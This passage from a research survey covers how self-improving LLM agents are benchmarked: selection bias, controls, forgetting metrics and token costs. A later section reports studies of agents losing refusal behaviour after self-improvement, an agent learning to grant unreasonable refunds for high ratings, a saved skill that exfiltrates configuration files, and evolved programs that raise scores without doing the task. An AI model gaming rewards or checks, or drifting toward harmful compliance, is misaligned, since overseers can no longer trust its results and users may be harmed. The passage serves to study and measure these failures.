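Part of TrainExplorer's advantage comes from people. Its developers collected more than 300 research papers on training, and the system uses them to plan what to try. In a test with one base model, removing this planning step lowered the score from 37.8 to 32.5 percent. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several other systems that have also raised scores on PostTrainBench by adding structure to the agent's work. One of them, AutoTrainess, builds human training expertise into the tools it gives the agent.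 A count of human examples would include none of this human input.

### Where the costs end up

The clearest saving is in the human work of writing tasks and answers in areas where a program can check the result. Absolute Zero and SSR did about as well as models trained on human tasks, without anyone writing an answer key. Post-training for a single narrow skill also now takes little compute. Where the check is weak, people spend some of the time saved on auditing.

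Self-improvement methods mostly shift compute from training to inference rather than reduce it. The DGM replaced training with inference, and even methods that change weights use much of their compute for inference. In SSR, seven-eighths of the GPUs generated attempts, which isn't training if "training compute" means only the computation that changes weights. A claim that a method needs less training compute can therefore depend on how its developers define the term, so comparing total compute is safer.

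Avoiding training can also mean giving up most of the possible gain. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), agents improve a small system by changing its data, its training program or its scaffold. Kimi K3 raised the system's score on SWE-bench Verified from 32.9 to 38.0 percent when it could change only the scaffold. When it could change any of the three, it raised the score to 51.7 percent without touching the scaffold. Spending more tokens on the search didn't reliably improve results. GPT-6 Astra used by far the most tokens across the five benchmarks and averaged 37.1 percent, slightly below Kimi K3's 38.3.

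Researchers usually report whichever resource their method saves. For the DGM, that is the money spent on one successful search; for MASS, the resources used in the training run; and for AutoDataBench, the tokens used by the agent that writes the tasks. *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026) goes further than most by reporting the input and output tokens for a round of improvement and the tokens used per point gained. Figures for abandoned runs and for the hours people spend on prompts, tests and audits are much harder to find. Nobody can work out the break-even point without those hours and the cost of running the finished agent.

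## Why one benchmark score does not show that an agent is evolving

A standard benchmark measures how good an agent is when it is tested. The score can't show whether the agent is still improving, or whether its own changes made it better. Researchers who infer either from the score rely on seven assumptions, and a self-improving agent can break all of them.

| Assumption | What a self-improving agent does |
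|---|---|
| The system is fixed | It changes its scaffold or weights, so a score describes only one version |
| Every task starts from the same state | It keeps memories and skills from earlier tasks |
| The order of the tasks is irrelevant | What it learns from one task affects how it handles the next |
| The tasks stay relevant and hard enough | It may soon solve nearly all of them, or move on to other work |
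| The test plays no part in choosing the system | It tries many versions and keeps the one with the best score |
| One run is typical | A lucky or unlucky early change can affect everything after it |
| Costs are comparable | It may make thousands of attempts before the test begins |

### What a reset hides

*SEA-Eval* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that most agent benchmarks clear the agent's memory after every task, which keeps the tasks independent but discards whatever the agent has learned. The paper compares two agents, OpenClaw and GenericAgent, with similar success rates, between 85 and 96.7 percent. On one task, OpenClaw used 31.2 times as many tokens as GenericAgent. When the agents repeated a task with their memories intact, GenericAgent's token use fell by about 68 percent. OpenClaw's barely fell, and it rose when unrelated tasks came in between. Success rates don't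 measure these differences in token use. Still, repeating a task is an easy test of learning, because an agent can pass it by storing the steps that worked last time.

OpenClaw's trouble with unrelated tasks also shows why task order matters. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that each change to an agent's memory or skills can affect both its later decisions and what it learns from later experience, so the same tasks in a different order can produce a different agent. An average over all the tasks hides this, but testing the agent at several checkpoints can reveal it.

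A fixed set of tasks can also become too easy. Claude Fable 5 solved 95 percent of SWE-bench Verified, leaving only 25 of the 500 tasks unsolved, so an agent at that level could keep improving for a long time without raising its score much.

### The best of 80 versions

Suppose a self-improvement run produces 80 versions of an agent, and none is better than the first. Each version has a 50 percent chance of solving any given task, and each attempts 60 tasks. These are the numbers of rounds and early test tasks in the DGM's run on SWE-bench. If the results are independent, chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of

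√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 0.065

or about 6.5 percentage points. The highest of 80 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.43 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is about

50 + 2.43 × 6.5 ≈ 66 percent

The agent seems to have gained 16 points, even though it hasn't improved. The chance that at least one version will score 65 percent or more is two in three, so this doesn't take unusual luck.

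If the researcher tests the winning version on 60 new tasks, its luck on the first 60 doesn't carry over, so its expected score is 50 percent. The new score still has a standard deviation of 6.5 points, which would fall to 2.2 points with 500 tasks. But if the researcher runs the top five versions on the 60 new tasks and reports the best result, the expected reported score rises to about 57.5 percent.

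In practice, versions differ in ability, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. If their true success rates also had a standard deviation of 6.5 points, the best of 80 scores would average about 72 percent, while the version that earned it would have a true success rate of about 61 percent on average. The gap is smaller when versions attempt the same tasks, because they tend to succeed and fail together.

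*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) reports this effect in searches for scaffolds that solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each search tried dozens of scaffolds on the 2024 problems and kept the best. On the 2025 problems, accuracy fell by more than 10 percent. A simple hand-written scaffold that takes a majority vote lost only about 5 percent, so harder problems may explain only part of the drop. It also beat every scaffold that the searches had chosen. The chosen scaffolds' accuracy was already lower than first reported when they were scored again on the 2024 problems with ten passes instead of three.

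As a remedy, Gideoni and colleagues suggest retesting only the top 20 percent of scaffolds. They estimate that this costs half as much as testing every scaffold that thoroughly. With this change and a more robust way of comparing results, their simplest search found a scaffold about as good as a majority vote over ten answers.

Passing more tests doesn't help if the program has adapted to the particular test cases. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports private-test scores for programs that four systems had improved on the public tests of programming contests. Two of the systems had overfitted on at least 30 percent of their problems. On one problem, a system's private-test rating fell by 1,610 points while its public score rose. *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office work, uses separate tasks for feedback, for choosing a version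 and for the final test, and freezes the chosen version before that test.

### How much the same agent's score can vary

An unchanged agent gets different scores when it repeats the same test. *Trace Evolution Bench* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran an unchanged agent four times on the same 40 coding tasks for each of three random seeds. With the model DeepSeek v4 Pro, the gaps between the best and worst of the four scores were 7.5, 5 and 12.5 points. Across the three models tested, the change from the first score to the last ranged from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 7.5. Someone who compared only the first and last scores could therefore conclude that an unchanged agent had improved.

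Runs of the same self-improving system can also develop differently. The DGM edits programs, tests them and builds on some of the results, which is a form of *evolutionary search*. Xing, He and colleagues (2026) write in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* that for most such systems, researchers report only the best of many runs and not how much the runs vary. The team raised average performance by 12.3 percent over the strongest standard method just by dividing model calls differently between parallel runs.

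The number of runs can even change which method looks best. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues ran three evolutionary methods 40 times on each of five tasks. On a task about planning data transfers, EvoX had the lowest expected score when each method got one run, but the highest when each got 40 runs and kept the best result. Which ranking matters depends on how many runs a user can do, so a single ranking is not enough.

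### Finding out what caused a gain

A real gain on fresh tasks may still have little to do with what the agent learned. Suppose its success rate rises from 40 to 55 percent over ten rounds. During those rounds, it may have started making more attempts at each task, its prompt may have grown much longer, or its developers may have switched to a stronger model, as happened during GEA's runs. With two independent attempts at each task, the original agent would succeed at least once 64 percent of the time. If a reliable verifier picked the successful attempt, the original agent would beat the improved one without learning anything.

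The basic control is an agent that starts out identical to the one being tested, gets the same budget and never updates itself. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) considers this comparison necessary to credit a gain to self-evolution, but identifies only four self-evolution benchmarks that include it. The budget should cover everything that could help, including each time a person resets the scene for a robot. *GDPevo* (2026) points out that if another agent organizes the test, that agent also has to stay the same, because it could mix up files or fail to restart a broken run.

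Li and colleagues subtract the unchanged agent's gain from the evolving agent's gain:

excess = gain of evolving agent − gain of unchanged agent

They count the excess as evolution only if it is larger than the gap between the unchanged agent's best and worst scores. They tested three methods that use records of an agent's work to add instructions or lessons to its prompt. Seven of nine runs passed with DeepSeek, but only three of 18 passed with GLM and MiniMax, and another three started from scores too different to compare.

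Even the DeepSeek result is weaker than it looks, because in four of the seven successful runs the evolving agent's own gain was no larger than the unchanged agent's normal variation. Those runs passed because the unchanged agent happened to score lower on its last run than on its first. Subtracting the unchanged agent's gain can remove a disturbance that affects both agents, but it also adds that agent's random variation to the result. Averaging several repeats of the unchanged agent would be safer.

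Another control tests whether the agent uses what it learned. Lin and colleagues had agents learn from simulated and real market data, then tested them with their stored skills or memories switched on and off. The most successful method, SkillBoost, scored 1.60 points higher than the unchanged agent on new tasks similar to those it had practiced. Switching off its skills lowered its score across the new tasks by 1.24 points, so the skills probably caused much of the gain. SkillOpt beat the unchanged agent by 0.76 points on similar tasks, but switching off its skills made almost no difference.

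Lin and colleagues also included a control that only added earlier experience to the prompt. Its lead of 0.54 was larger than the leads of four of the eight methods that stored memories or skills. A developer who compared those four methods only with an agent that remembers nothing would have missed that adding earlier experience to the prompt works better.

### Evolution against simple sampling

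A stricter equal-compute control uses the whole budget on a much simpler search. Most of these comparisons involve programs for one fixed problem, such as packing 26 circles into a square, rather than agents that modify themselves. They are still relevant because the DGM and its successors use the same kind of search.

Gideoni and colleagues compared two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system with far more components. In random sampling, a model writes many programs from scratch and the researchers keep the best. In sequential sampling, the model also sees a random selection of its earlier programs that ran without errors, regardless of their scores. Every method got $20 per problem and equally little expert advice. On nine mathematical problems, sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six, and random sampling did so on four. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve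 on eight of ten optimization problems when every method wrote 50 programs.

Random sampling did less well in machine-learning competitions. It matched or beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, in only two of ten, while sequential sampling did so in six. Gideoni and colleagues also had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem, so their comparison has the same weakness as many of the studies they criticize.

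The researchers found that how people set up a problem could matter more than the search. On one problem, where lower is better, all the methods improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers reformulated the problem, all the methods reached 0.3482. Expert hints in the prompt also mattered. ShinkaEvolve reached its published circle-packing result in all three runs with hints, but in only one of three without them.

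Two larger experiments used a simple baseline that always edits the best program found so far. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 search designs on 12 combinations of model and problem, using more than 3.1 million model outputs. No design was reliably best, and variants of the elaborate system OpenEvolve generally did worse than simpler designs. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) used the baseline to set a record for circle packing among published methods, in under five hours on eight H100 GPUs. The baseline also did better than repeated sampling, which suggests that building on earlier attempts helps even when archives and other added components don't.

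Beck and colleagues also tried changing the model's weights during the search, using a training method that makes random changes to the weights and moves toward those that score well. On circle packing, this improved the average program, but the best program was better when they set the learning rate to zero, so the model learned nothing. Ordinary repeated sampling from the unchanged model found an even better one. An agent's average can therefore improve while its best result gets worse, so researchers need to decide in advance which one matters.

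Some apparent discoveries only adjust numbers in an existing program. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from partway through evolutionary runs on mathematical problems and tuned their numerical settings with a standard optimizer, using 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best result of the full run. The evolutionary search had still produced the program's structure, but the optimizer could do the work of many later rounds with much less computation.

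### Counting tokens instead of programs

Many comparisons let each method generate the same number of programs, which favors evolution because each evolved program uses more tokens. An evolutionary prompt contains the program to be edited and often others from the archive, while a prompt for random sampling contains only the problem. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) analyzed 600 logged runs and found that one evolved program used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for a program sampled from scratch. They gave both approaches the same number of tokens, which allowed about six times as many random samples.

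Evolution's lead was then 5 percent or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method. In the other three, all on a geometry problem called the Heilbronn triangle, it led by 23 to 28 percent. Oved and colleagues conclude that the reported advantage is often "an accounting artifact", but counting tokens seems to have made only a modest difference in their results. Evolution's average lead fell from 9 percent with equal numbers of programs to 7 percent with equal tokens.

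Checking the programs made a much bigger difference on a task about scheduling 300 database transactions. The best evolved program scored five times the random-sampling result by scheduling only three transactions. After the team required complete schedules, the lead of the method that produced it fell to 2 percent over random sampling. As with the DGM version that removed its markers, selection favored a program that raised its score without doing the task.

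### The case for evolutionary search

Developers of evolutionary methods, however, have evidence that these methods help. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compares its full method with repeatedly prompting the model with the initial prompt and solution. The full method had better average results on all the paper's benchmark problems and needed fewer samples. This suggests that the feedback matters, although counting samples doesn't account for the extra tokens in longer prompts.

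Unequal compute is a weaker objection to the comparison in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026). In each round, GPT-5 proposed 80 changes to the program that trains a small language model. From the second round on, it did clearly better when it could build on earlier results than when it sampled the same number of ideas independently. Testing each idea required a training run on eight GPUs, which probably used far more compute than the longer prompt needed to include earlier results, so it was reasonable to give both methods the same number of ideas.

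How a method uses its earlier results also matters. El and colleagues found that showing a model all its previous agent designs worked worse than showing it none, while evolutionary selection among them improved performance. On a programming-contest task in *The FM Agent* (2025), an adaptive rule for choosing parents scored 58 percent higher than random choice, averaged over five runs. This supports choosing parents carefully, but it doesn't show that evolution beats independent sampling.

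Oved and colleagues also regard evolution's margins over random sampling at equal token counts as lower bounds, because random sampling had nearly stopped improving when the comparison ended, while evolution was still improving. The Heilbronn result suggests that evolution helps when a good program can keep getting better through many small edits. For many other problems, fresh attempts seem to do almost as well, and a developer can check this with little compute by trying them first.

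### Why static benchmarks are still useful

Running a static benchmark takes much less compute than most of these controls. Oved and colleagues' 40 runs of one method on one task used an average of 194 million tokens each, and a fair comparison needs several methods and tasks. A developer can run a finished agent once through a fixed set of tasks and get a rough idea of whether it is any good. Gao and colleagues consider such tests essential for establishing a baseline, comparing agent designs and measuring ability after a separate phase of training. Developers who use the same tasks and scoring rule can also compare their agents without repeating the whole self-improvement run.

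The fixed rule also makes it harder for developers to redefine success after seeing the results. A test of evolution involves many more choices, such as when to test the agent, which control to use, and whether to measure accuracy, tokens or the number of new skills. Developers who make them afterward can probably find a number that improved, such as Yunjue Agent's ratio of new tools to tool use. Li and colleagues reduced this freedom by choosing their three methods before looking at any scores on the held-out tasks.

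## Measuring learning, forgetting and transfer at checkpoints

Xi and colleagues suggested testing whether an agent can keep learning without forgetting what it could already do, acquire skills by pursuing goals it sets itself, and apply what it has learned in new environments. Developers who want to choose their measures before a run can start with these three abilities. To track them separately, researchers freeze the agent at several checkpoints and test each frozen copy on held-out tasks.

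The benchmarks that work this way mainly measure forgetting and transfer. They reveal little about an agent's ability to set its own goals, because they give every agent the same tasks to make the results comparable. The experiments with Voyager and LMA3 are still better examples of how to test that ability.

### Three measures from one table of scores

Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how a model can learn a series of tasks without getting worse at the earlier ones. In 2017, David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato introduced three measures for it, which also suit agents. They require a test on every task after each round of learning. Suppose an agent learns three tasks in order and gets these scores:

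| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | | 25 | 25 |
| After learning task 1 | 80 | 30 | 20 |
| After learning task 2 | 70 | 75 | 35 |
| After learning task 3 | 60 | 72 | 78 |

Let R_{i,j} be the score on task j after learning task i, b_j the untrained score on task j, and T the number of tasks. Then

average score = (1/T) Σ_{j=1}^{T} R_{T,j}

backward transfer = (1/(T−1)) Σ_{j=1}^{T−1} (R_{T,j} − R_{j,j})

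forward transfer = (1/(T−1)) Σ_{j=2}^{T} (R_{j−1,j} − b_j)

The average score uses only the bottom row: (60 + 72 + 78)/3 = 70. Backward transfer compares the final score on each earlier task with the score just after the agent learned it. Here it is [(60 − 80) + (72 − 75)]/2 = −11.5, and the negative value means the agent forgot. Forward transfer compares the agent's score on each later task just before learning it with the untrained agent's score on that task. It is [(30 − 25) + (35 − 25)]/2 = 7.5, so earlier learning helped with later tasks.

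All three numbers leave out useful detail. The backward transfer of −11.5 averages a serious loss of 20 points on task 1 and a trivial loss of 3 on task 2. Forward transfer leaves out the agent's score of 20 on task 3 after it learned task 1, which is five points worse than with no training. An agent that never learns anything has a backward transfer of zero, which is better than that of the agent in the example, so backward transfer means little without the average score.

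An agent can forget even when its weights don't change. A new instruction may contradict an old one, or a search of a crowded memory may return the wrong skill. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) notes that self-evolving agents have made large gains on benchmarks with a single kind of task, and tests them on streams in which the kind of task changes.

### How EvoPathBench works

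Lin and colleagues designed EvoPathBench, released in September 2026, to follow one ability at a time as an agent keeps learning. Their trading results in the previous section come from this benchmark. The agent trades an asset in a simulated market for 24 time steps and can place orders at three of them. The simulator imitates price patterns from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. There are six families of task, each with its own regularity. In one family, prices keep drifting in the same direction, and in another they return to an underlying value. The score for an episode is

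score = final wealth / starting wealth − 1 − 0.01 × violations − 2 × excess drawdown

Drawdown is how far the account has fallen from its peak, and only the part beyond a set limit counts as excess. If the limit is 20 percent and the account falls 25 percent, the penalty is 0.10.

The model, its tools and the program that runs it stay fixed. Only the stored material changes, meaning memories, skills or workflow rules. The benchmark has 1,800 task streams, each with five learning episodes and a chance to update after every one. That gives six checkpoints, including one before any learning. At each checkpoint, the researchers test a frozen copy of the stored material on held-out episodes, and the agent never sees the results. There are 600 streams of each type:

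| Stream | The five learning episodes | What the held-out episodes test |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | All from one family | Whether learning carries over to new episodes |
| Interference | Two from one family, then three from other families | Whether the agent keeps what it learned at the start |
| Reversal | Three under one rule, then two under the opposite rule | Whether the agent gives up the outdated rule |

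Lin and colleagues use the two controls from the previous section: an agent that goes through the same stream without updating, and a copy of the evolving agent with its stored material switched off. They define a method's gain as its lead over the agent that does not update.

They measure forgetting in the interference streams as

loss = max(0, score at checkpoint 2 − score at checkpoint 5)

and then subtract the average loss of the non-evolving agent. To find rare disasters that an average would hide, they also compare the worst 20 percent and the worst 10 percent of losses.

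### SkillBoost and SkillOpt

SkillOpt and SkillBoost both keep a written skill document and test proposed changes on cases drawn from earlier experience. SkillOpt makes a small edit and saves it if the average score rises. SkillBoost writes several alternative documents and saves the one with the largest gain, if few cases get worse. Their results differ much more than you would expect from these descriptions. The results are probably in percentage points of starting wealth.

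| Measure | SkillBoost | SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on similar new tasks | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| Gain on shifted tasks | 0.54 | −0.27 |
| Extra forgetting, average | −0.21 | 0.53 |
| Extra forgetting, worst 20 percent | −1.04 | 2.77 |
| Extra forgetting, worst 10 percent | −1.66 | 5.20 |

A shifted task poses the same problem but presents the market data differently or changes the agent's opponents. SkillOpt improved performance on similar tasks but reduced it on shifted ones, which is consistent with it having learned details of the practice tasks. SkillBoost's gain on shifted tasks was about a third of its gain on similar ones.

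SkillOpt's score fell in 20.8 percent of cases, compared with 23.6 percent for the non-evolving agent, so it didn't forget unusually often. But when its score did fall, the average drop was 5.6 points, against 3.1 for the non-evolving agent. An average over all tasks could easily obscure this difference, which would matter to a developer planning to deploy the agent.

The non-evolving agent had nothing to forget, so its losses must be random variation. SkillBoost's negative figures mean its score dropped less than that of an agent with no stored skills, which may reflect steadier trading more than good retention. Backward transfer is easier to interpret because random gains and losses tend to cancel out. It was +0.86 for SkillBoost, −0.72 for SkillOpt and −0.08 for the non-evolving agent.

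SkillBoost is not a clear winner, for several reasons. Lin and colleagues developed it themselves, and it used 2.4 times as many extra tokens as SkillOpt for an overall gain that was 46 percent larger. An average gain across many streams also doesn't guarantee a gain for the agent that a particular stream produces. Lin and colleagues ran one finished SkillBoost agent 50 times on a similar task and 50 times on a shifted one. It beat the non-evolving agent in 43 runs on the similar task but did worse in 48 runs on the shifted task.

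The order of the tasks mattered even more. In a small test, Lin and colleagues gave each method the same five episodes in three orders. In the original order, SkillOpt gained 5.6 points and SkillBoost lost 0.2. In the reverse order, SkillOpt lost 3.9 points and SkillBoost gained 5.9. Testing only one order could therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about which method was better.

No method reliably discarded an outdated rule. The largest improvement, 0.72 points after two updates, came from a simple memory that accepts a new rule from a single episode. But the agent with that memory had started 0.63 points below the non-evolving agent, so most of its improvement only made up that deficit. None of the improvements on reversal streams was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

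The skill documents can help models other than the one that wrote them. Lin and colleagues gave skills written by Qwen3.8-Max to the smaller Qwen3.8-27B, and SkillBoost's document raised its score by 1.96 points. Training the smaller model on records of the larger one's work raised the score by 2.19 points, but adding the document took no training compute. Neither approach helped Qwen3.5-9B much.

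### Good changes that never get saved

An agent that improves by trial needs to produce good changes and then recognize them. Lin and colleagues tested these steps separately by scoring every candidate change, including those the agent had rejected, on held-out episodes.

Going from one candidate to four raised the best candidate's gain by 0.50 points. However, the gap between the best candidate and the one the agent saved widened by 0.16 points, and the gain on shifted tasks fell by 1.46 points. As with picking the best of 80 versions, choosing from more candidates makes a misleading winner more likely.

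The selection cases agreed with the held-out results only about 57 percent of the time. Lin and colleagues then added safeguards that accept a change only if it improves the average and doesn't make too many cases worse. Agreement was still about 56 percent. The rate of harmful updates fell from 12.4 to 6.2 percent, but the rate of missed improvements rose from zero to 16.5 percent. The safeguards still improved results on both similar and shifted tasks, mainly by making the agent accept fewer changes, which is sensible when it can't reliably tell good changes from bad ones.

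One SkillBoost update shows how a safeguard can block learning. The market's rule had just changed, and the agent had three candidate documents that affected its scores:

| Candidate | Average change on earlier tasks | Change on the new task | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.7 | +3.4 | +0.3 |
| B | −2.9 | +12.1 | +0.8 |
| C | +5.3 | −8.9 | +1.7 |

SkillBoost saved none of the candidates. It rejects a candidate if at least 25 percent of cases get worse, and the averages imply that there were only four cases, so one worse result was enough for rejection. Candidates A and B each did worse on an earlier task, and C did worse on the new one. Without this safeguard, SkillBoost would have saved C, which had the highest average but was the worst choice under the new rule. To choose B, the agent would have needed information that some of its earlier tasks were out of date. For Lin and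 colleagues, the central difficulty is that a test on old tasks can't by itself distinguish harmful forgetting from necessary revision.

### What SEA-Eval measures

EvoPathBench measures how well an agent does its work, while SEA-Eval, from Jiang and colleagues, focuses on how many tokens the agent needs. SEA-Eval has 32 tasks that involve using websites or working with files and programs on a computer. The researchers can change details in each task, such as a file name or a website, to test the agent on the same task in a slightly different form.

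The benchmark arranges its tasks into 92 sequences. Some repeat the same task three times and then give two variants, which shows whether the agent has learned a method or just memorized the steps. Others put three unrelated tasks between two attempts at the same task or a variant of it. In one condition, the agent starts with 20 irrelevant skills in its memory, as it might after months of use.

The table gives average token use, in thousands, for the 12 easy tasks.

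| Agent | First attempt | Third attempt | First variant | Second variant | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenericAgent | 199 | 64 | 96 | 140 | 95.0% |
| Claude Code | 252 | 100 | 172 | 105 | 91.7% |
| Codex | 129 | 115 | 107 | 158 | 85.0% |
| Hermes | 356 | 227 | 234 | 299 | 65.0% |
| OpenClaw | 1,905 | 1,119 | 869 | 898 | 96.7% |

Experience helped GenericAgent most when the task was identical. On the second variant, it used more than twice as many tokens as on its third attempt, though 30 percent fewer than on its first. Codex improved little, but it started with the lowest token use, so it had less room to improve. The comparison between agents is rough because Codex ran on GPT-5.5 and the others on Claude Opus 4.6, and three agents had a 15-minute time limit.

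Jiang and colleagues call OpenClaw's tiny reduction in median token use "pseudo-evolution". But its mean token use fell by 41 percent between the first and third attempts, so token use must have dropped sharply on a few tasks that had needed many tokens. The median and the mean support opposite conclusions here, which is a good reason to report both. The interference test is better evidence against OpenClaw. After three unrelated tasks, its median token use on a variant was 22 percent higher than before, while GenericAgent's was 29 percent lower. Jiang and colleagues found that OpenClaw sometimes memorized an answer, which greatly reduced token use on exact repeats but didn't help with variants.

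A fall in token use is a real saving but an incomplete measure of learning. The success rates in the table cover whole sequences, so they don't show whether an agent became more reliable with practice. The main results also come from easy tasks, where success rates had little room to rise. And SEA-Eval doesn't test whether an agent can start improving without a person to supply tasks, so it leaves out the self-set goals that Xi and colleagues wanted to test. Jiang and colleagues list this as future work, along with users' subjective preferences.

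EvoPathBench tests agents only on trading and doesn't let them create new tools. It also includes only five updates, which is few for an agent meant to learn continually. Among other benchmarks with ordered tasks, SEA-Gym tests new tasks and retention but only partly covers changed rules, according to Lin and colleagues' comparison. PAST-Bench covers new tasks and changed rules but only partly tests retention.

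### Getting better at the work and worse at refusing

An agent could do well on all these measures while becoming more willing to help with harmful tasks. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call such unintended harmful change *misevolution*. They looked for it in agents that changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow.

SE-Agent, a coding agent, spent three rounds on SWE-bench Verified and wrote down strategies from its attempts. AFlow, a system that searches for better workflows, spent 20 rounds improving how an agent solved programming problems. Neither process was related to safety. The researchers then asked both agents to write harmful programs. In the table, "with fix" means they added a warning to the prompt, such as an instruction to treat memories as references, not rules.

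| | Before | After | With fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE-Agent: refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| SE-Agent: attack succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| AFlow: refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| AFlow: attack succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

AFlow's final workflow made three attempts at each program and had a model combine them into one answer. That step favored detailed answers, so it could pick a working attack over a harmless imitation when the attempts included both. Running a safety test at each checkpoint would have revealed this problem, which was not apparent from reading the workflow.

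Changes to the weights had a similar effect. Models scored lower on safety tests after training with Absolute Zero, and checks every ten training steps showed that the decline was gradual. A short round of safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its rate before Absolute Zero training. The starting models had not had the usual safety training for assistants, so this experiment is weaker evidence about the loss of trained safety than the one with SE-Agent.

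Safety can also collapse suddenly. Shao and colleagues gave an agent with memory a simulated customer service job of 100 rounds and tested it after every ten. Its behavior was stable until round 60. Shortly before that, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to associate refunds with good ratings. This was one simulation with ten test questions, but it illustrates why safe results at a few early checkpoints are not enough to conclude that an agent will stay safe.

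The results for tools are harder to interpret. Agents built on eight models created and reused tools in unsafe ways in 56 to 76 percent of cases. There was no comparison in which the same agents did the second task without a stored tool, so this shows poor security practice but doesn't establish that self-improvement made it worse. When the public code available to import contained hidden malicious parts, even the best model refused it only 7.3 percent of the time. An explicit instruction to check for safety raised that rate to 69 percent.

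### Harm from harmless experience

Agents can become less safe without learning from anything harmful, so these results don't necessarily mean that the agents had stored something bad. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents learn only from harmless tasks on websites and in simulated homes. They used seven models and three safety tests, and the share of harmful requests that the agents carried out rose in all 21 combinations. Some of the increases are small enough to be chance on their own, but chance is very unlikely to push all 21 in the same direction.

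The researchers also ruled out prompt length as the cause of the drop in safety. In one test, GPT-4o carried out 37 percent of harmful requests with no stored experience, 51 percent with it, and 38 percent when the experience was replaced with ordinary instructions of the same length. They favor the explanation that agents learn how to get things done from records of completed tasks, which contain no examples of stopping. Agents became less safe when they retrieved more of these records, and their safety did not recover in longer runs of over 800 steps.

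Adding records of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then also began to refuse harmless requests. A safety checkpoint therefore has to include both harmful and harmless requests, because an agent could otherwise pass by refusing everything.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, tracked harmful instructions from the task in which an agent learned them to a later one. In their example, a user asks a coding agent to set up a routine that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save this as the standard method. Much later, someone asks for the standard setup on a new project. The agent finds the saved skill and sends the files, although the new request is harmless.

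SkillMisevo-Bench has 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Each sequence alternates groups of malicious and harmless tasks and ends with three harmless tasks in a new session. The researchers erase everything between tasks except the skill library, so harm that reappears at the end most likely came through the skills. They check separately whether the agent wrote an unsafe skill, retrieved it later, and acted on it, since a single failure rate wouldn't show which of these steps went wrong.

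All 21 combinations of agent and learning method wrote unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into the new session. Learning made the agents more useful on harmless tasks in 15 combinations and more harmful on malicious tasks in 17, so ranking methods by usefulness alone would have favored some dangerous ones. Mao and colleagues also tested a defense that checks skills when the agent writes them and again when it retrieves them. The defense cut the OpenClaw agent's harm in the new session from 21.3 to 4.0 percent, with little loss of usefulness during learning.

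SkillMisevo-Bench measures what happens after an agent has completed malicious tasks, and nearly half of its tasks are malicious, so it can't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. All four agents ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, and the results may differ with a model that refuses more of the malicious tasks.

### A reporting checklist

Ren and colleagues recommend that every report on a self-improving agent include the agent's starting performance, performance after a fixed budget, learning curve, transfer to held-out tasks, regressions and costs. The table combines these six items with their more detailed advice on judges and on finding the cause of a gain.

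| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Starting performance | Scores before any self-improvement |
| Fixed budget | The budget, the checkpoints, and the rules for accepting changes and stopping |
| Learning curve | Scores at every checkpoint, not just the best one, with the average and variation over several runs |
| Transfer | Scores on held-out tasks, preferably private ones or ones written after the model's training data ends |
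| Regressions | How often the agent fails tasks it used to solve, its worst results, and its safety violations over time |
| Costs | Compute, tool use, time, and the amount and kind of human help |
| Judge, if there is one | Its model version, prompt, scoring guide, evidence and budget, with a different judge for the final results |
| Cause of the gain | Scores after removing or swapping the part that changed |

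The EvoPathBench results are a reason to add a test with the same tasks in a different order. Lin and colleagues' main EvoPathBench experiments, with ten methods and two models, used 1.84 billion tokens, which would cost about 36,000 yuan (roughly $5,000) at list prices. Most of those tokens were used to run and check the agents, and only 6 percent to write the updates. A team that can't afford that many experiments can test fewer methods and still keep the non-evolving agent, the repeated runs and the second task order.

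## Testing whether the agent gets better at improving itself

A learning curve that rises at every checkpoint shows that an agent is getting better at its tasks, but not necessarily at improving itself. Good edits accumulate even when the agent's ability to make them stays the same. The curve's slope is also an unreliable measure of this ability. It can flatten while the ability improves, because the remaining tasks are harder, and a single lucky edit can make it steeper.

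A more direct test is to give an early improver and a later one the same starting agent and budget, and compare how much each raises that agent's score. This takes much more compute than a learning curve, because each improver needs its own search, and preferably several.

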